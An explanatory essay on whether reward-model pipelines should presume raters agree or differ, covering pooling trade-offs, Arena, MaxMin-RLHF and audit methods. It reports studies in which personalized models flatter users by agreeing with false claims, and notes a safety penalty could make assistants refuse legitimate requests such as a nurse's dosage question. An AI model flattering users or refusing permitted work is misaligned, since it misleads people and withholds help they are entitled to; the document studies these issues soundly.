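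*The Sign Estimator* proposes an alternative to standard pooling, which it criticizes for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. But Aiyer and Shao note that this work assumes a form of symmetry in how people's preferences vary, while their own results don't. The difference matters for cases like the 70/30 population, where the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

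### If people remember what they said

All these results about repeats assume that one person's answers are independent, given what that person prefers. A person who recognizes the question and repeats their earlier choice violates this assumption. Suppose everyone prefers A by 0.104, but on the second occasion 39% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, while the rest answer afresh. People then give the same answer twice 69.8% of the time, the same rate as in the 70/30 population. A developer who didn't account for memory would conclude that people have lasting differences, even though they all have the same preference.

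Gölz and colleagues make no assumption about how a person's choices are related and note that two answers to the same question may be perfectly correlated. In that case, asking someone twenty times adds nothing to their first answer. Aiyer and Shao's average score would then always have the same sign as the ordinary vote, and in the 70/30 population it would favor A however many times people were asked. Their result therefore avoids the limit that Gölz and colleagues found only to the extent that repeated answers contain new information.

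This assumption becomes less plausible with every repetition. A person may forget a comparison they saw once a few days ago, but will probably notice when it appears for the twentieth time. The Russian roulette method makes the problem worse because it gives the most weight to the longest runs of answers.

Waiting before repeating a question makes people less likely to remember their first answer, but it gives them time to change their minds, as some participants in the kidney-allocation study may have done. A developer who counts those changed answers as noise would underestimate how much people differ from one another at any one time.

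A developer could also have the two AI models write fresh answers for each comparison, so nobody sees the same texts twice. But the strength of a person's preference would then vary with the quality of each answer. The person's overall win rate would average over that variation after the curve is applied, so the original problem would recur within one person.

Shirali and colleagues' method is a more promising way to deal with people remembering their earlier answers. It can learn patterns from one person's answers to different questions and use them to estimate how that person would answer the same question twice. The developer then has to assume that the model generalizes correctly, instead of assuming that people forget.

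Strength of preference is another problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula infers it only from how consistently someone chooses. The minority's 3 units mean that its members pick B 95% of the time. The calculation that B is better on average counts this as three times as strong a preference as picking A 73% of the time. But someone who always applies a simple rule, such as choosing the shorter answer, may be just as consistent without caring much. If noise varies between people, even unlimited independent repeats show only how often each person picks B, not whether B gives people more utility.

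### What Arena's votes could settle

Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to each, so its ranking has the same weakness as a pooled reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the average utility of Arena's top-ranked model could be roughly β times lower than another model's. For some ways of choosing which models to compare, this factor could be unlimited. They find this concerning because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

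Aiyer and Shao report that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is about 2.7 votes per user, more than the highest average in their simulations, 2.24. The number of votes per person is not the main obstacle, but the total may still have been too small because Arena has many more than five models to rank.

Aiyer and Shao's methods need the same person to compare the same two models on the same task several times, but Arena's users normally bring a new prompt and see a new pair of models. Votes on other tasks don't count toward this requirement, because the theory allows a person's preferences on one task to be unrelated to their preferences on the next.

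Real people are probably more predictable than that. Someone who prefers short answers about cooking may well prefer them about travel too, so votes on different prompts could reveal a lasting taste. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied pairs can identify one person's preferences if these depend on a fixed list of features. But the person must compare at least as many different pairs as there are features, and the developer needs to know how often they would choose each answer, not just which one they chose once. With 2.7 votes from the average user, even a taste for short answers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

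## Which default does more damage in value learning

When people have given too few answers to show whether they differ, a builder will sometimes merge people who disagree (false agreement). The builder will also sometimes mistake noise or a misreading for disagreement (false difference). The harm from each error depends on how far people are from the average, how many answers they give, and what the finished system does with the estimates of their views.

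### Where the two errors break even

Suppose someone's true position is d points from the population mean. Complete pooling gives them the mean as their estimate, so their squared error is d², however much data arrives. No pooling gives them the average of their own n answers, which has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The two errors are equal when

n = σ² / d²

If rater noise has a standard deviation σ of 25 points, someone 10 points from the mean needs about 6 answers before their own average estimates their view better than the mean does. Someone 5 points away needs 25. In the running example, members of the minority are 30 points from the mean of 70, so a single answer is enough for them. Everyone else is 3.3 points from the mean and would need 56 answers.

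The table shows the typical error, in points, for people who have each given six answers:

| | Member of the minority | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 30 | 3 |
| Partial pooling | 16 | 5 |
| No pooling | 10 | 10 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error over the whole population, but no pooling would work better for the minority, and complete pooling would work better for everyone else.

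A builder can also estimate the average view of a group. Suppose m members answer once each, the group's mean is D points from the population's, and the members' true positions vary around the group's mean with variance ω². The group's own average then has an expected squared error of (ω² + σ²)/m, and it breaks even with the population mean when

m = (ω² + σ²) / D²

If half of a community's members hold the minority view, the community's own average becomes the better estimate once about five of them have answered. If a group's mean is only 5 points from the population's and its members typically vary by 10 points, 29 members need to answer. A pipeline with thousands of raters can get that many answers even if each person answers only once. Presuming that groups differ therefore takes much less data than presuming that individuals do, as long as the builder knows who belongs to which group.

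All of these figures weight errors equally, regardless of whom they affect. Over the whole population in the running example, complete pooling and no pooling do equal harm at about 6 answers per person. If each squared point of error harms members of the minority ten times as much as it harms others, that point falls to between 1 and 2 answers. If it harms them a tenth as much, the point rises to 30.

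### Why false agreement may be worse

One argument against presuming agreement is that the error from complete pooling does not depend on the amount of data. Extra data therefore makes the developer more confident without improving the estimate for an unusual person.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model that can keep learning about a person. Its encoder turns a few of the person's earlier choices into a short list of numbers that describes their preferences, and the reward model takes this list as an extra input. Training pulls the lists toward a shared starting distribution, which makes the method a form of partial pooling.

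In one test, two simulated users compared answers, one choosing the more helpful and the other the more honest. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed, so no model that ignored the user could do much better than 50%. A standard reward model predicted 47% of the choices and the new method 76%. In a simpler test, simulated users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about dogs and cats. The standard model scored 95% and the new method 100%. Pooling the users' choices reduced average accuracy only slightly because the errors were confined to the comparison between dogs and cats.

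False difference can also cause an error that more answers won't reduce, because more answers only average out random noise. If someone whose true position is 75 always reads "bluntly" as "rudely", their average may settle at 40, which is 35 points off, while the population mean is only 5 points off.

Another argument concerns who bears the cost. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had GPT-4 play the raters in two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on everyone's choices. They varied how many raters came from each group:

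| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had happened by the time the minority was a third of the raters. A developer could easily miss it, because a test population with the same 10:1 mix as the raters would show an overall accuracy of about 69%, the same as with equal groups.

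Pooling doesn't always favor the majority. In a simulated maze, Poddar and colleagues had some users guide a robot to one goal and some to another. The robot that learned from pooled preferences headed for a place that neither group wanted. Presuming difference can also hurt minorities, because small groups supply little data. In simulations of NUTMEG, which learns separate labels for each group, the majority's labels would often have been more accurate for a 10% minority than the ones NUTMEG learned for it.

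Training can also turn a small error in the reward model into a large change in behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained system multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. In the population where 70% mildly prefer a blunt answer and 30% find it insulting, a pooled reward model gives the blunt answer a reward 0.104 higher than the alternative's. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.05, the trained system will be blunt 89% of the time, although the blunt answer won only 52.6% of comparisons. If β is 0.02, it will be blunt more than 99% of the time.

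Chakraborty and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write movie reviews. In their data, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

However, optimization magnifies errors in a personal reward model in the same way. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the answers that training selects, because training favors high-scoring answers, including ones that no rater judged. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that this danger may be greater for personal reward models, since they learn from limited and possibly narrow feedback. The warning is not a measured result, but the reasoning is sound. Still, an error in one person's reward model mostly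 affects that person, while an error in a shared model affects every user.

The last argument is that a builder who presumes agreement has no reason to collect the data that would prove the presumption wrong. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a college-admissions chatbot that learns from pooled feedback to mention the Pell Grant less. In a 2024 UW News Q&A, Natasha Jaques, a senior researcher on the project with Poddar, used this example to explain why the team wanted reward models that adapt to individuals.

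Once the chatbot rarely mentions the grant, users will rarely get to compare an answer that mentions it with one that doesn't. The company then gets little new evidence that anyone wants the information. Low-income students may also stop using the chatbot, which would make the remaining users look even more alike.

Recruiting a more varied set of users might not solve this. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when a system can learn individual preferences from users' choices, and finds that users have to differ in ways that could change the system's recommendations, not just in their general demographics. A company could serve students from fifty countries and still learn nothing about the value of grant information if none of them needed financial aid.

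Wrongly presuming that people differ can also hide the evidence that the presumption is wrong. A builder who records every unusual answer as a sincere view has no reason to check whether the rater misread the question. An assistant that gives people only what they already seem to like learns little about what else they might like. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personalization systematically narrowed the range of answers from the 13 models it tested.

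A builder who keeps each person's feedback separate can merge it later, but one who stores only anonymous comparisons cannot sort them by person afterward. I think this is the most important difference between the two defaults, because it determines whether the builder can correct a mistake. Keeping the records also takes fairly little extra work. Poddar and colleagues point out that their method adds only one requirement to standard training, several comparisons known to come from the same person, and these are easy to get when raters work in batches.

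### Why false difference may be worse

A separate reward model for each person has to learn from very little data. In Raj's study of PRISM, separate estimates of only two numbers needed about twenty ratings per person to beat shared estimates. A full reward model has to learn far more than two numbers.

Personalizing a reward model can also make it lose what it learned from everyone else. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) started with a reward model that already scored well on safety and reasoning, then trained it further on individuals' preferences. On two datasets, the model became much better at predicting those preferences but substantially worse at safety and reasoning. On a third dataset, of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, neither changed much. The paper attributes this to the dataset leaving little room for personalization.

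Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, also found little gain on the Reddit summaries when they divided 21 raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three figures are close to chance, so the result may reflect the weakness of the models more than any similarity between the raters.

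These results count against training on individuals with no pooling, but less against allowing for difference. Poddar and colleagues tested their partly pooled method on data from a single simulated user, where there were no differences to find. It scored 77.2%, compared with 77.0% for a standard reward model. Allowing for difference did not lower the score, although this test had plenty of data.

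A system that presumes difference may also mistake careless answers for real differences in preference. Poddar and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the choices given to their encoder. With a quarter of them reversed, their method still predicted preferences better than a standard reward model. With half reversed, the choices carried no information about the user, and the method did about as well as the standard model. However, their simulated users came in only a few types, which makes it easy to guess someone's type from a few noisy answers, and real people vary in more ways.

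People may also lie. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could adapt to users with harmful aims. But Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that raters in pooled training may also benefit from misreporting their preferences, since this can move the shared reward toward what they want. Lying to a pooled system changes everyone's assistant, whereas users who lie to a personalized one mostly make their own assistant worse, unless they lie to get help harming other people.

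Personalized systems may also flatter their users. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages that invite a chatbot to agree with something it should question, such as a false claim or an unfair judgment of another person. They counted how often 14 models agreed. When they put a profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. It also rose when they added a conversation with a different simulated user, so knowledge of the user is not the only cause.

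*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* also found more agreement with users, and identified user profiles as the main cause. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored profiles to more agreement in several models, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1. All three studies examined information about users in the model's input. None trained personal reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about training that presumes people differ.

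A model trained on a pooled reward can also learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how validating the preferred and alternative answers were in three public datasets of human preferences. In one collection of Arena votes, the preferred answer was more validating in 28% of comparisons and less validating in 20%. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of validation was 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study diverse values, people responding to such claims preferred the less validating answer slightly more often. How much flattery a model learns therefore depends on whom developers ask and what they ask for.

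Presuming difference could also discard standards that people share. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what particular users want. Models without a user profile did better than chance, which the paper attributes to a partial overlap between personal and general preferences. A personal reward model trained from scratch would have to relearn that overlap from each person's few answers.

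In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalization but would keep universal safety constraints. She accepts that personalization can trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or help someone manipulate them. Her position is stronger than full personalization because it doesn't make every standard a matter of individual taste, though someone still has to decide which standards are universal.

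It's hard to say how much people agree about safety in general. The split between Black and White raters over the "lynching tree" conversation shows real disagreement, but it comes from a dataset of attempts to provoke a chatbot. That dataset is weak evidence of how often people disagree over everyday requests, or over obviously dangerous ones such as instructions for making a biological weapon.

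A developer who estimates a thousand different rewards has no single target for training. This is a problem for a company that wants to release one assistant, but it is a problem of how to use the estimates, and it doesn't justify assuming that people agree.

### Estimating differences without building a different system for everyone

A builder can presume that people differ and still give everyone the same system. The college chatbot could give every student one sentence about the Pell Grant and offer to explain more. The students who need the grant would find out about it, and the rest would lose a few seconds. To choose this design, the company needs to know that a minority of students strongly need the information.

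A single model can also be personalized to many people. Poddar and colleagues trained one robot controller that takes a description of the user as input and adapts its behavior accordingly. They suggest letting the developer specify topics on which the system should not adapt to the user. Jaques told UW News that some information probably shouldn't be personalized, and mentioned showing people several answers as an alternative.

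Chakraborty and colleagues kept a single assistant but trained it with several reward models. Their method assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. It then trains the assistant by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and changing the assistant to raise it. In mathematical terms, the method looks for

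the policy π that maximizes the smallest of R₁(π), R₂(π), …, Rₖ(π)

where Rᵤ(π) is the average reward that policy π gives to group u. (The full version also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

In the main test, GPT-4 compared the trained assistants' answers with those of the original model. With a 10:1 mix of raters and a single reward, the assistant won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With the worst-off rule, it won 57.5% and 60%. The minority also did better under the rule in tests with two other pairs of groups. The preferences were simulated and there were only 50 test prompts, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that training can help a minority without making answers much worse for the majority when one answer can satisfy both.

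When no answer can satisfy both groups, helping the worst-off group is a further moral choice that the data cannot settle. A builder could instead maximize average utility, give more weight to the worst-off without ignoring everyone else, or look for an answer that everyone can tolerate. *MPO* (2025) relates the worst-off rule to weighted averages by showing that, under any policy, the average is lowest when all the weight goes to the group doing worst. The rule therefore ignores how many people are in each group.

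Choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off group also requires more information than comparisons provide. We can use the Bradley-Terry formula to infer how much a group prefers one answer to another, but not how well off the group is with either. Suppose the majority prefers a blunt answer by 1 unit and the minority prefers a gentle one by 3. If both groups get zero from the gentle answer, the blunt one gives the minority −3, so the rule selects the gentle answer. If both groups get zero from the blunt answer, the gentle one gives the majority −1, so the rule selects the blunt answer. Both cases predict the same comparisons, so we can't determine from comparisons alone which answer the rule should select.

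Someone therefore has to decide how to compare people's welfare before applying the rule. Poddar and colleagues faced a related problem because their model learned rewards on very different scales for different users. They replaced each answer's reward with the probability that the user would prefer that answer to others. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but it compresses strong preferences, just as ordinary votes do.

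A rule that prioritizes the worst-off group also makes it more harmful to presume differences that don't exist. If a few careless raters look like a separate group that nothing satisfies, the rule will keep changing the assistant to please them. If a group wants help with fraud, refusing will make it the worst-off group. A builder who uses the rule therefore needs good evidence that each group is real, and has to decide which preferences count.

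### Tone, medical facts and dangerous requests

The relative cost of the two errors also determines how much evidence a builder should require before treating someone as different. Let p be the probability that an apparent difference is real. Acting on it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of false difference / (cost of false agreement + cost of false difference)

The relative harm of the two errors determines how probable it must be that people differ before a pipeline should presume that they do. If wrongly presuming agreement and wrongly presuming difference are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly presuming agreement is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%, and if wrongly presuming difference is 99 times as harmful, it is 99%.

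For the tone of an assistant's writing, neither error usually does much harm, and users can object if they dislike the result. Suppose a builder knows the two clusters of views in the running example. After someone gives blunt correction a single rating of 40, the chance that they belong to the minority is about 21%. That would be enough to treat them as part of the minority if wrongly assuming agreement did four times as much harm as wrongly assuming difference, perhaps because insulted users leave while the others hardly notice a gentler tone. If both errors did equal harm, the builder would need three ratings averaging 40, which raise the chance to about 61%.

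An assistant for a new user should start with the shared default and adapt quickly, but only in tone. Someone who dislikes blunt correction may still want to know about a mistake, and an assistant that stops correcting them has mistaken a preference about tone for a preference for agreement.

Medical facts call for a different approach. Antibiotics don't cure the flu, because a virus causes it, and that is true no matter who is asking. If a rater prefers an answer that says they do, the preference most likely comes from a mistaken belief, and the rater still wants a true answer. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalization can distort factual answers, because models mix up information about the user with what they know about the world. The study was not specifically about medicine, but it would be dangerous for a model to repeat a patient's misconception back to them.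 GeekWire reports that Jaques also thinks her team's method has to guard against preferences for misinformation.

Complete pooling isn't a good guide to medical facts either, since most raters can share the same misconception. For these questions, a builder should presume that people agree in wanting the truth, but should get it from medical evidence and qualified experts.

Feedback pipelines shouldn't presume that people agree about medical decisions. One patient may accept severe side effects for a few more months of life, and another may not. An assistant that wrongly presumes agreement could steer someone toward a treatment they wouldn't have chosen, so it should ask about their priorities. It should also adapt to facts about the patient, such as a penicillin allergy, but these change which answer is correct and don't reflect a difference in values.

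Dangerous requests are the hardest case for a presumption of difference, because mistakes mostly harm people other than the user. If a system wrongly decides that someone has a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, many others could die. With a threshold of 99%, the simple model of blunt correction would require eight ratings averaging 40 before treating someone as a member of the minority. For the most dangerous requests, no number of ratings would be enough, because even knowing for certain that a user sincerely wants the instructions would not be a reason to provide them.

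In such cases, a builder should therefore presume agreement about what the system does, so that it refuses everyone alike, but should still presume difference when estimating how dangerous a request is. The few raters who object may know something the others don't. A chemist might recognize a harmless-looking question as a step toward a weapon, and in the lynching conversation, most of the Black raters saw a danger that most of the White raters did not. Pooling all these judgments would lose the warning that such raters provide.

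Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way of using disagreement without personalizing refusals. They penalized answers for which their reward models estimated a wide spread of scores. This greatly reduced how often the reward models favored harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The disagreement in their data was between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the test doesn't show that the method would work for disagreements between people. The penalty could also make an assistant too cautious about legitimate requests that divide raters, such as a nurse's question about a drug's lethal dose.

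## How to audit a pipeline's default

An audit should establish which presumption a pipeline makes and whether it misrepresents anyone. Researchers have tried some of the six steps below on human feedback. Others come from official statistics or medicine and are still proposals for this use.

| Step | Data needed | Result that counts against the pipeline | Tried on feedback data? |
|---|---|---|---|
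| 1. Find the default | Predictions for invented raters | Predictions never move, or move all the way after one answer | In part |
| 2. Check the records | The raw judgments | No rater codes, shared items or repeated questions | Yes |
| 3. Test for false agreement | Group membership, held-out answers | Predictions miss a group's average answer by more than noise explains | Proposal |
| 4. Test for false difference | Rater codes, held-out answers | Personalizing helps just as much after shuffling the raters | On related data |
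| 5. Plant known answers | Simulated raters, a copy of the pipeline | It often finds differences that aren't there or misses ones that are | On methods for combining labels |
| 6. State a margin and the power | An estimate of the noise | The developer reports "no difference" from data too sparse to show one | Proposal |

A developer can carry out every step. Outsiders need access to the reward model and the raw judgments, because they can learn little from the finished assistant about how the developer combined the judgments.

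### Finding the default

The auditor first records what the pipeline predicts for a rater who has given no answers. For a standard reward model, the auditor only needs to read the list of inputs, because it includes nothing about the rater.

If the pipeline does use information about raters, the auditor feeds it invented answers one at a time. Suppose it predicts 70 for a new rater's view of blunt correction, and 66 after a single rating of 40. The prediction has moved 4 points out of a possible 30, so the weight w on the rater's own answer is about 0.13. With n for the number of answers given, the auditor then calculates

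n × (1 − w) / w

This is how many answers a rater must give before their own average counts as much as the shared estimate. In the example it is between six and seven. The pipeline presumes difference if the number is near zero and agreement if it is very large. In simple partial pooling the number stays the same as answers accumulate. If it keeps growing, something is limiting how far the estimate can move, as happens in PAL when a person's view is more extreme than every prototype. The auditor should also check whether naming the new rater's community changes the starting prediction.

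*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test on real preferences. Language models predicted how 32 trained raters would choose between chatbot answers, first with no information about the rater and then with one, two, four or eight of that rater's past judgments. The past judgments improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, and they helped most when they included the rater's spoken explanations.

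Some defaults are harder to spot because they are in the code that fills in missing labels. When a group has not labeled an item, Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG finds items that the group did label and that the other groups labeled the same way as this one. It then averages the group's estimated labels on those items. This presumes that the group agrees or disagrees with the others on the unlabeled item as it does on the matching ones, which could be wrong if the unlabeled item is the one that divides them.

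### What the records allow

The later tests need data with a code that identifies each rater across items, items that several people judged, and questions that the same person answered more than once. Without repeated answers, an auditor cannot tell lasting differences between people from noise.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) set out to compare pools of raters but found that two of four well-known datasets could not support the comparison. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item and their disagreement about it can't be measured. PRISM is still useful for studying how one person's scores relate to each other, as Raj's work showed. HelpSteer2's public release contains combined scores for each answer, with no rater codes and no choices between paired answers.

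If a developer has deleted the rater codes, the auditor should report that the presumption of agreement can't be rebutted in practice, though this doesn't show that the pipeline misrepresents anyone.

### Why an unchanged ranking is weak evidence

If a developer tells an auditor that the overall results are the same whoever the raters are, that is not much reassurance, because individual raters can still disagree. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. The dataset's creators assumed that raters of the same type would not vary, but Jha's study shows that the two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

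Jha focused on the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, which avoids having to break ties within a pool. The experts and the crowd gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items (a tie counts as a verdict) and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a dataset with six other models, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. If the items on which a pool was split are included, the MultiPref figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

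Yet the experts and the crowd ranked the six models in the same order, and the same was true in MT-Bench. Many of the reversals canceled out in the averages. Changing the pool moved a model's win rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, while the gaps between neighboring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair had a 38% chance of changing places but did not. When Jha redrew the items at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the draws.

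Fitting more models into the same range of win rates narrows the gaps between them. With ten evenly spaced models, the probability that at least one changes rank is 0.86, and with twenty it is 0.9997. These figures assume that the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent across models, which is hard to check with only six. A model that changes rank may only swap with its neighbor. Even so, the unchanged ranking mostly reflects how far apart these six models happened to be.

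Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so reversals could affect them even when a ranking does not change. Jha presents this as a conjecture and did not train any reward models.

The 9.2% also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers hold different views. If all raters came from a single population and each picked the more popular answer 82% of the time, two random pairs would still choose opposite winners on about 9% of the items where both pairs were unanimous. A better test would use all the items on which the four raters split two against two. If the type of rater made no difference, a third of those splits would put the two experts against the two crowdworkers by chance, so a share well above a third would be evidence of a difference. Jha doesn't report this comparison, but the data would allow it.

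The three language models that Jha tried as judges were cheaper than asking the people concerned, but poor substitutes for it. The main problem was that they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the order of the answers changed. On items where they gave the same verdict in either order, all three also agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all items this difference was smaller, and for two of the three it was compatible with zero.

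### Comparing predictions with a small group's answers

To test for false agreement, the auditor compares the pipeline's average prediction for the members of a group with the average of answers the pipeline has never seen. The same kind of check showed that Medicare had underestimated deaths at small hospitals.

When raters choose between answers, the auditor compares the share of each group predicted to pick each answer with the share that actually picks it. In the population where 70% mildly prefer a blunt answer and 30% find it insulting, a pooled reward model predicts that 53% of any group will pick the blunt answer, but only 5% of the people who find it insulting would. Raters who have given few answers should be one of the groups, since the default affects them most.

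Even when the prediction for a group is bad, the group's own average may be worse. Lesage, Beaumont and Bocci address this problem in *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* (Statistics Canada, 2022). They point out that the usual error figures for small-area estimates are averages over all areas, while most users care only about their own area, especially if they think it is unusual.

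Write v for how far an area's true value is from the shared target, and τ for the typical size of such departures. Partial pooling has a lower expected squared error than the area's own average when

|v| < τ × √((1 + w) / w)

where w is the weight on the area's own data. The limit falls as w rises, so areas with plenty of data need only a moderate departure before their own average is better. The same formula works for a rater. In the running example, someone with six answers has a w of 0.49 and τ is 10 points, so the limit is about 17 points. Members of the minority are 30 points from the mean and would be better off with their own averages.

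Because v is unknown, Lesage and colleagues offer two ways to judge whether it is within the limit. The first assumes that departures follow a bell curve, calculates the probability that v is within the limit, and switches to the area's own average if that probability is below 50%. The second is a hypothesis test that keeps the pooled estimate unless the data would be surprising for every v within the limit.

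For a rater whose six answers average 40, the probability is about 65% and the test gives a p-value of about 0.11. At the usual thresholds of 50% and 5%, both methods keep the pooled estimate, which is the wrong choice for a member of the minority. At thresholds of 75% and 25%, which Lesage and colleagues also tried, both switch to the rater's own average. A stricter threshold therefore means that a pipeline needs more evidence that a rater differs before it stops presuming agreement.

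The researchers tested both methods on simulated unemployment rates for 140 Canadian cities, four of which they made extremely unusual. In the unusual city with a sample of 10 people, the pooled estimate was still better. In those with samples of 501 and 3,773, the city's own average was much better, and both methods usually detected this. In the one with a sample of 100, the city's own average was slightly better, but the probability method gave pooling a 97% chance, on average, of being better. That mistake did little harm because the two estimates were about equally accurate. Overall, the probability method worked better than the test. Both methods would be new to feedback data, where views may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

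### Shuffling the raters

To test whether apparent differences between raters are real, the auditor randomly shuffles the records among the raters and checks whether personalization still helps. If it helps as much as before, the gain didn't come from knowing the individual. If the gain disappears, it reflected something lasting about each person.

The auditor should retrain the pipeline after shuffling the records. Suppose everyone in the running example has given six answers. A single shared estimate predicts a new answer with a typical error of 26.9 points, most of which is noise that no method could remove. Partial pooling lowers this to 26.0. If the auditor gives the trained pipeline someone else's answers without retraining it, the error rises to 27.8, because the pipeline gives these answers as much weight as the right ones. The benefit of personalizing then looks like 1.8 points when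 it is 0.9. A pipeline retrained on shuffled records would learn to give the mismatched answers no weight, and its error would return to the shared estimate's 26.9.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found the same exaggeration in a system that uses a person's past articles to help sort news into categories. Replacing the person's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but the system was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained without history.

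Much of the 10.1-point drop from swapping in a random user's history came from subject matter, since a random user's articles are usually about different things. When the researchers kept only the category labels of the past articles, a random swap still lowered performance by 8.7 points. For users the system had not seen in training, a person's own history was only 0.65 points better than a similar user's, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Romanova and colleagues recommend testing on new users and comparing the results with those from similar users' histories and from a model trained without history. Their task involved news, but raters who bring their own prompts, as in PRISM, also differ in subject matter.

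If several raters judged the same items, the auditor can avoid the problem by shuffling the raters' identities within each item. Chen and colleagues did this 5,000 times for people's written explanations, keeping the answers to each item fixed and randomly swapping which rater had given which. The raters' average effect on the explanations' features was about six times as large with the true identities as with shuffled ones.

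A few shuffles are enough to estimate the size of a gain. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) applied the test to video recommendations and found that twenty shuffles instead of five changed the result by at most 0.11 percentage points. Showing that a gain is not due to chance takes more shuffles, because five cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

The auditor should also be careful about claims that personalization helps only a few people. In the news study, a tenth of users accounted for about half of the total effect of swapping histories. Romanova and colleagues calculated how concentrated the effect would look with so few articles per user if it were actually the same for everybody, and got almost the same concentration. Chance could similarly explain part of Raj's finding that partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of people.

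A pipeline can pass the shuffle test without having learned anything about values. He et al. let raters answer "neutral", and among the ten who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, how often a person chose it on one task correlated at 0.73 with how often they chose it on the other. A model that learns this habit will predict the person better, and it will pass the test because shuffling the raters removes that gain. A model can also pass by learning that a rater scores harshly or always reads "bluntly" as "rudely".

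### Planting agreement and difference

In real data nobody knows who truly disagrees, so the auditor can't count the pipeline's mistakes directly. Instead, the auditor simulates two datasets, one in which all raters hold the same view and one in which a known minority differs. Both match the real data in number of raters, answers per rater and careless answers. The auditor then runs the whole pipeline on each. The rate of false difference is how often the pipeline finds disagreement in the first dataset, and the rate of false agreement is how often it misses the minority's disagreement in the second.

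Suppose a pipeline flags a rater as different when their average answer is more than 20 points from the population mean of 70. With six answers each, it would wrongly flag 5% of raters in a population that agrees, and miss 16% of a minority whose true position is 40. With two answers each, it would wrongly flag 26% and miss 28%. The auditor can then weigh these error rates by the harm each error does.

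Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG in this way and released the code that generates their simulated raters. They found from the simulations that NUTMEG tends to overestimate disagreement when there is very little, which they could not have learned from their real data.

Simulations only test for problems that the auditor thought of. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) demonstrates this with a tool for diagnosing why a medical model makes more errors for some groups of patients. On simulated patients, the tool identified the cause in all 144 cases when it was told which features to examine. When it was given the wrong features, it missed the model-driven cause in all 48 cases without any warning. An auditor of a feedback pipeline should therefore also simulate a group that agrees with everyone but misreads the question. Most pipelines would probably record this group as having a different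 view, which the developer needs to know.

### Making "no difference found" mean something

Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons why an audit might find no disparity: none exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in all three cases. In their simulations, the number of significant results for a trait correlated at only 0.56 with the size of the gap between groups. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

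The auditor should decide before looking at the data how large a gap would matter, and report the chance of detecting a gap that size. Claiming agreement requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap is smaller than that. Suppose a gap of 10 points would matter and single ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a true 10-point gap 80% of the time takes answers from about 70 members. If the true gap is zero, the equivalence test needs about 77 members for an 80% chance of showing that it is under 10 points. With 10 members, the audit would miss a 10-point gap about four times in five.

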